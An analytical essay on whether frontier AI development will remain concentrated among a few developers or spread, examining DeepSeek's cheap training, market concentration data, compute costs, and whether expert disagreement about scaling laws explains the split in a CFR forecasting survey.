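DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025 are the closest thing to a test of cheaper training. The company reported that training V3, released in December 2024, cost about $5 million, not counting the research behind it. R1, its reasoning model, followed a month later. DeepSeek published both models' weights and described its methods, so rivals of every size could learn from them.

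Cheaper training spreads only near-frontier and older capabilities to many developers. If it mainly helped small developers, we would expect many of them to reach the frontier and the leaders to spend much less. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of model creators rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most newcomers specialised in open models, while the number of creators with closed models stayed fairly stable. Some creators only modify other developers' models, so the count does not show how many could train one from scratch. The number of companies running models for customers also rose, from 27 to 90.

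It is hard to tell how much of this DeepSeek caused. According to *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell by about 90 percent in the first 16 months, before V3 existed.

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing capacity in 2025 and planned to spend far more in 2026, which suggests that cheap training had not made large budgets pointless.

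Customers also mostly stayed with the leaders. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet consistently handled less than 30 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Their share rose until August 2025 and then fell. The Toulouse School of Economics article predicts this kind of split, in which customers who gain little from AI choose the cheap option and those who gain most pay for the best model.

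In 2026 DeepSeek was still about eight months behind the frontier. Other Chinese developers had caught up with DeepSeek, so the group just behind the leaders had grown, but the frontier had not spread. This fits Pilz and colleagues' account well. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a slowdown, because the leaders' revenue was growing fast and they could afford to put their savings into larger models.

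### What could keep the frontier concentrated

Secrecy can keep leaders ahead without their having to widen their spending lead every year. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Still, secrecy seems a fairly weak defence, since followers have often copied new methods within months. If the frontier advanced more slowly, followers would have more time to rediscover each idea before the next one arrived. A leader could still keep its advantage if its AI produced new methods faster than departing employees could spread them.

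Compute for experiments is a stronger advantage. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a small share of research compute. A follower that could only just afford a run as large as the leader's would therefore have little left for finding out which methods work. If scaling slowed, progress would depend more on finding better methods, so the leader's larger budget for experiments might matter even more than it does now.

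Leaders also need chips to serve customers, whose payments fund their research. A follower with an equally good model but few chips can't earn as much from it. It could let cloud companies run the model, as several Chinese developers do by publishing their weights, but those companies would then keep much of the income.

Customers' habits may add to this advantage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a business that learns to adapt one developer's AI more cheaply the more its customers use it, which makes switching less attractive. The effect weakens if the business can reuse what it has learned with another model. Demirer and colleagues found that even among firms using several models, most gave over 90 percent of their work to one. Yet Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, so loyalty to a particular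 developer doesn't seem strong, and it protects a leader less than the leader's chips do.

Most developers do not own those chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. A company that owns chips could favour its own AI division, and Korinek and Vipra warn that Microsoft could use its position as OpenAI's supplier against OpenAI. OpenAI has since added other suppliers, which reduces this danger.

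There are far fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

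| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The top row measures whose models people use, not how many developers build frontier models. The lower rows need not limit that number, because one chip supplier can sell to dozens of developers. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for one of these inputs would barely change the cost of the final product, and that the real threat is losing the supply altogether. That gives governments a lot of power. The US already restricts Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and it could continue to do so whether or not scaling laws hold. A government could also nationalise a leading developer or forbid it to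 publish its methods. Such decisions could keep the number of frontier developers low even if training became cheap.

Competition for researchers could either concentrate frontier AI or help it spread. Korinek and Vipra write that researchers want to work where chips are plentiful, and that newcomers must pay extra to attract them. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising development costs had persuaded these start-ups that the market could not support so many developers. If costs stopped rising, researchers at start-ups would have less reason to join a larger company, and those at leading companies would have more reason to leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

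### What could spread it

Caputo expects investors to spread their money among more developers if scaling becomes less predictable, but they could also stop funding AI. In a 2024 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Korinek warned that disappointing results could make investment unprofitable and bring on an "AI winter". A winter would probably hurt followers first. Z.ai depends on investors because its spending on research compute is about twice its 2025 revenue, whereas Google and Meta can fund AI from their other businesses.

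Lower profits can also mean fewer developers. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose how capable to make their AI and then set prices. When the market is too small to support both, only one remains. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If staying at the frontier costs very roughly $15 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic's current revenue, minus the cost of running their models, could support nearly three developers. If a slowdown halved that remaining money, it could support only one. If the money stayed the same and developers cut their research spending to $5 billion each, it could support eight.

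*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI models will become a commodity, like early railway and utility services, and that most of the profit will go to businesses that use them. This could well happen in much of the market. But low prices do not make research easier to fund, so AI models could become cheap and widely used and still have very few developers.

Followers might also enter the market by using leaders' idle chips. A leader that stopped doing larger training runs might have spare capacity, but at present it could easily use that capacity to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. xAI did rent out its Colossus 1 data centre in 2026, but to Anthropic, which was already one of the leaders. If demand collapsed and chips became cheap, everyone could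 buy more of them, but the ratio between large and small budgets would stay the same, so cheap chips would help followers catch up only if the leaders stopped buying.

Small, efficient models spread capability faster than anything else. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card match earlier frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Small models could affect the number of frontier builders only indirectly, by taking so many customers that the leaders could no longer afford to build more advanced models. There was little sign of that in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that weaker models dominated translation and role-play, while programmers mostly used models close to the frontier.

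State-funded projects could add frontier AI developers without needing customers. Governments have spent on this scale before to support chipmaking. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion in the US, €43 billion in the European Union and $47.5 billion in China's latest fund. At $15 billion a year, each sum would pay for about three years of frontier development. A slowdown would make such projects more realistic, because the cost would stop rising while a government was still building its data centres.

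Even so, two dozen of them would cost $360 billion a year. If training became ten times cheaper and the leaders could gain nothing by spending more, the total would fall to $36 billion, or $1.5 billion each. Dozens of governments and companies could plausibly afford that.

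## Does disagreement about scaling explain the split among experts?

Disagreement about scaling probably explains part of the split among CFR's experts, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the split. It could do so only if experts disagreed about scaling, drew opposite conclusions about concentration as a result, and held their views firmly enough to leave the middle of CFR's slider nearly empty. There is good evidence that experts disagree about AI progress, but much less evidence that this disagreement determines what they expect about concentration. The wording of CFR's question could also have divided experts who agree about scaling.

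### Do experts disagree about scaling?

CFR didn't ask about scaling, so the evidence comes from other groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). Respondents divided 100 percent among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it beats people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent on average, but the middle half of their answers ran from 17 to 60 percent. The AI specialists' answers were spread just as widely.

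Forecasts of computing capacity show less disagreement, at least between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey on the capacity of very large data centres, which was 36 GW in 2024. The median expert expected 92 GW by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster 86 GW, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasters' written reasons differed more, with some attributing the building boom to a bubble and others expecting AI agents to bring in much more revenue.

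Some of the disagreement may also be about words. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On this curve, scores reach 90 percent at about 10²⁵ FLOP and approach a ceiling near 95 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute beyond that point adds only one or two points, but that is 20 to 40 percent of the roughly five points remaining. The scaling formula, with an exponent of 0.155, predicts that the same increase in compute will remove 30 percent of the reducible loss. The "wall" is therefore roughly what we would expect if the scaling law held, and two experts could accept this curve but disagree about whether scaling was failing.

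Other doubts concern money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if their investments fail to earn revenue, which would slow the growth of training compute without disproving the formula.

### Do views on scaling decide views on concentration?

CFR's totals can't answer this. Let s be the share of experts who expect scaling to continue, a the share of them who predict concentration, b the share of the other experts who do, and c the share of all experts who do. Views on scaling then account for this fraction of the variance in predictions:

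s(1 − s)(a − b)² / (c(1 − c)).

In CFR's survey, 46 percent of experts predicted concentration, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the split is explained by disagreement about scaling. Suppose half the experts expect scaling to continue. If 92 percent of them predict concentration and none of the others do, the total is 46 percent, and views on scaling account for 85 percent of the variance in their predictions. The total is the same if the shares are 71 and 21 percent, but views on scaling then account for only a quarter of the variance. If both shares are 46 percent, views on scaling account for none of it.

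Published arguments show that people can combine the two beliefs in different ways.

| | Frontier AI stays concentrated | Frontier AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling continues | Segal: middle powers "will never be able to catch up" | Gundlach and colleagues: models with small budgets "shall inherit the earth" |
| Scaling slows | *Power Couple?* comes closest: a small market supports only one developer | Caputo: followers catch up when pretraining reaches a limit |

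Each of these positions has conditions or caveats. Segal's prediction also requires AI that can rapidly improve itself, and Caputo doubts that a crowded frontier would last. The case that frontier AI would stay concentrated through a slowdown has to be put together from separate arguments. *Power Couple?* is about the size of the market and makes no forecast about scaling, but a slowdown that disappointed customers could shrink the market. A leader with ten times a follower's compute would also keep that advantage if both compute budgets stopped growing.

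Gundlach and colleagues call their conclusion "contrary to prevailing intuition", which suggests that most people connect continued scaling with concentration. Their argument is about how well models perform, so it doesn't show that dozens of builders would be at the frontier by CFR's moving standard. But a respondent persuaded by it could reasonably choose the diffused end of the slider while expecting scaling laws to hold.

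The follow-up by Fogelson and colleagues separates the two questions more clearly. They expect "concentration in some areas; diffusion in others" from the same growth in compute, depending on whether the useful measure of capability has a ceiling. They also prove that slower growth need not change whether the gap between leader and follower closes, only how long that takes. Suppose compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, say t⁴ for the leader and t² for the follower, so that both growth rates fall every year. The gap still closes on any measure where it closes under exponential growth, and still persists on the others.

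### Evidence from conditional forecasts

Karger and colleagues directly tested a similar explanation, though for the economy instead of the AI industry. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to predict several economic outcomes, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. They then divided the total variance into disagreement about which scenario will happen, disagreement about what follows from it, and each forecaster's own uncertainty.

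The economists disagreed a lot about how fast AI would improve, but this hardly affected their economic forecasts. Disagreement about AI progress accounted for 0.3 percent of the variance in their forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, and disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 16.1 percent. Nearly all the rest was individual uncertainty. For the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households, the figures were 0.5 and 13.8 percent.

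The result may not carry over fully to frontier AI, because the number of AI developers depends more directly on AI progress than GDP does. Two people who assume "rapid" progress may also mean different things by it, and the method counts that as disagreement about effects. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people with opposite forecasts disagree about the technology.

In a 2025 pilot study by METR, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple before 2029, while ten superforecasters gave 8 percent. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. The groups had therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would reach that level.

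On disasters and drastic changes in energy use, the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5 percent and the experts' were above 18 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about this. The figures are fragile because the study had 18 participants, but it shows that conditional questions can reveal a lot about why people disagree.

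### Are the views strong enough to empty the middle?

Moderate views could leave the middle of the slider empty or fill it, depending on how people answered. Suppose respondents place a concentrated future at 10 and a diffused one at 90, and answer with the average of the two, weighted by probability. Someone who gives concentration a probability p then answers

90 − 80p.

The answer falls between 40 and 60 if p is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. At least a quarter of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow AI progress a probability in that range. If CFR's respondents were equally unsure about scaling and based their answers on it, at least a quarter of them should have answered between 40 and 60, but only 10 percent did.

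One possibility is that they held firmer views than the economists. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers to answer questions about AI's future with ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the right answer. On one question the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, and readers were similarly overconfident throughout. But CFR reports that its own respondents were humble about their predictions.

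The experts may instead have marked the outcome they thought most likely. Someone 55 percent sure of concentration would then choose the same end of the scale as someone 95 percent sure. Mild disagreement about scaling would be enough to leave the middle empty, but so would mild disagreement about anything else that affects concentration.

### Rival explanations

The slider's labels may have made it hard to identify respondents who expected a moderate number of builders. If "2-3 actors" means 2.5 and "dozens" means 36, a respondent could move the slider in proportion to the number of builders or treat each doubling as an equal step.

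| Builders expected in 2035 | Position in proportion to the number | Position with equal steps for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 26 |
| 8 | 16 | 44 |
| 10 | 22 | 52 |
| 20 | 52 | 78 |

If people answer in proportion to the number of builders they expect, an answer between 40 and 60 means 16 to 23 builders, which is a rather unusual forecast. Someone who expects ten builders would answer 22 and be counted among those who expect concentration. We may therefore learn little from the empty middle about how many experts expect five to ten builders. CFR's slider on governance didn't have this problem, because "partly coherent" has an obvious place on it. But the labels don't explain why so many people chose the diffused end.

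Respondents who judged a fixed level of capability would have chosen that end almost regardless of their views on scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. Even if a dollar bought only 1.9 times as much effective compute each year, repeating that run in 2035 would cost about $1.5 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. CFR's instructions ruled out judging a fixed level of capability, but nobody knows how many respondents kept them in mind.

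If respondents confused using AI models with building them, their answers would shift in the same direction. Gundlach and colleagues also model a user who only runs AI models and spends a fixed amount per token. They assume the size of model this user can run grows ninefold a year. A well-trained model nine times larger takes about 81 times the training compute, because the training data must grow too. The leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user eventually catches up and can run the best model available. A respondent thinking of users could therefore expect very wide diffusion even if scaling continues.

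Expectations about world politics are another possible cause. In a separate survey of geopolitical forecasters, Aylward and colleagues found that only 7 percent expected the US to be the dominant power in 2036 and 4 percent expected China to be. People who expect power to spread among many countries may assume that AI will spread too. But a world without one dominant power could still have two AI powers. According to Segal, the US had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, so a respondent who counts countries could easily expect two builders of frontier AI.

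Respondents may also have reasoned from older technologies. CFR suggests that some had nuclear arms control in mind when they answered its question about a treaty. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which fits neither end of the slider. The respondents old enough to remember most of the Cold War were also the least likely to expect concentration, which counts against the nuclear comparison. Their answers fit better with computers, which they saw go from rare machines to household goods. The comparison with computers can mislead, though, because billions of people use them but very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

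The explanations based on misreading have an advantage over the scaling explanation because they don't require experts to disagree about the future. Respondents who followed CFR's definitions would cluster near the concentrated end, along with many who expected ten builders. Those who thought of today's models, or of users, would cluster near the other end. There is no direct evidence for either kind of explanation. The age gap is the only published pattern that any explanation has to fit, and the scaling explanation fits it only if younger respondents were more likely to expect continued scaling.

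### How good are forecasts like these?

Most forecasts of recent AI progress have been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts also underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem around 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

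The panel that predicted the growth of data centres also badly underestimated AI's progress in programming. Its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15.

Epoch AI found a more mixed record when it reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Their median forecasts were very close on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of the error. People who forecast capabilities well might therefore still misjudge how many developers the market can support, which depends heavily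 on revenue.

The review also helps explain why disagreement about AI's future can last. Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, so neither group had much reason to change its mind after a year of results.

But experts do change their minds over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Its survey overlapped with CFR's by almost two weeks. Repeating CFR's survey could show whether predictions of concentration had changed too. None of these track records includes forecasts of how many developers will reach the frontier, so they help little in deciding which of CFR's camps to trust.

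### Questions that would test the explanation

A direct test would ask each expert for a number and define what it counts. The questions could be:

- At the start of 2035, how many companies will have trained a model from scratch that is within six months of the best one?
- How likely is it that the compute in the largest training run will grow at least threefold a year from 2030 to 2034?
- How many companies do you expect at the frontier if it does, and how many if it doesn't?
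- What will it cost a company to stay at the frontier for a year in each case?

The second question uses compute because outsiders can estimate it, whereas developers rarely publish the losses needed to check the scaling formula. The cost question matters because Brandt and Segal's explanation depends on cost. An expert could expect compute to keep growing and still expect frontier AI to become affordable.

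Researchers could then calculate where each disagreement comes from. In this made-up example, "concentration" means that at most three companies are at the frontier.

| Expert | Chance that scaling continues | Chance of concentration if it continues | Chance of concentration if it slows | Overall chance of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
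| C | 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| D | 40% | 40% | 20% | 28% |

A and B would look much like C and D on CFR's slider. But A and B disagree only about scaling, so that accounts for all 56 points between them. C and D differ by 40 points on the chance that scaling continues, and on average they think it has a 20-point effect. Multiplying the two (0.40 × 0.20) attributes 8 of the 58 points between them to their disagreement about whether scaling continues. The other 50 come from different views of what scaling would do to the industry.

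The survey could test the rival explanations by randomly assigning respondents different versions of the question. Half could use CFR's slider while the others typed a number, and half could see a reminder that using a model doesn't count as building one. With as many respondents as CFR had, a difference of more than about ten percentage points between two halves would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the reminder alone shifted many answers from dozens of builders to a few, much of the split would have come from how respondents understood the question.
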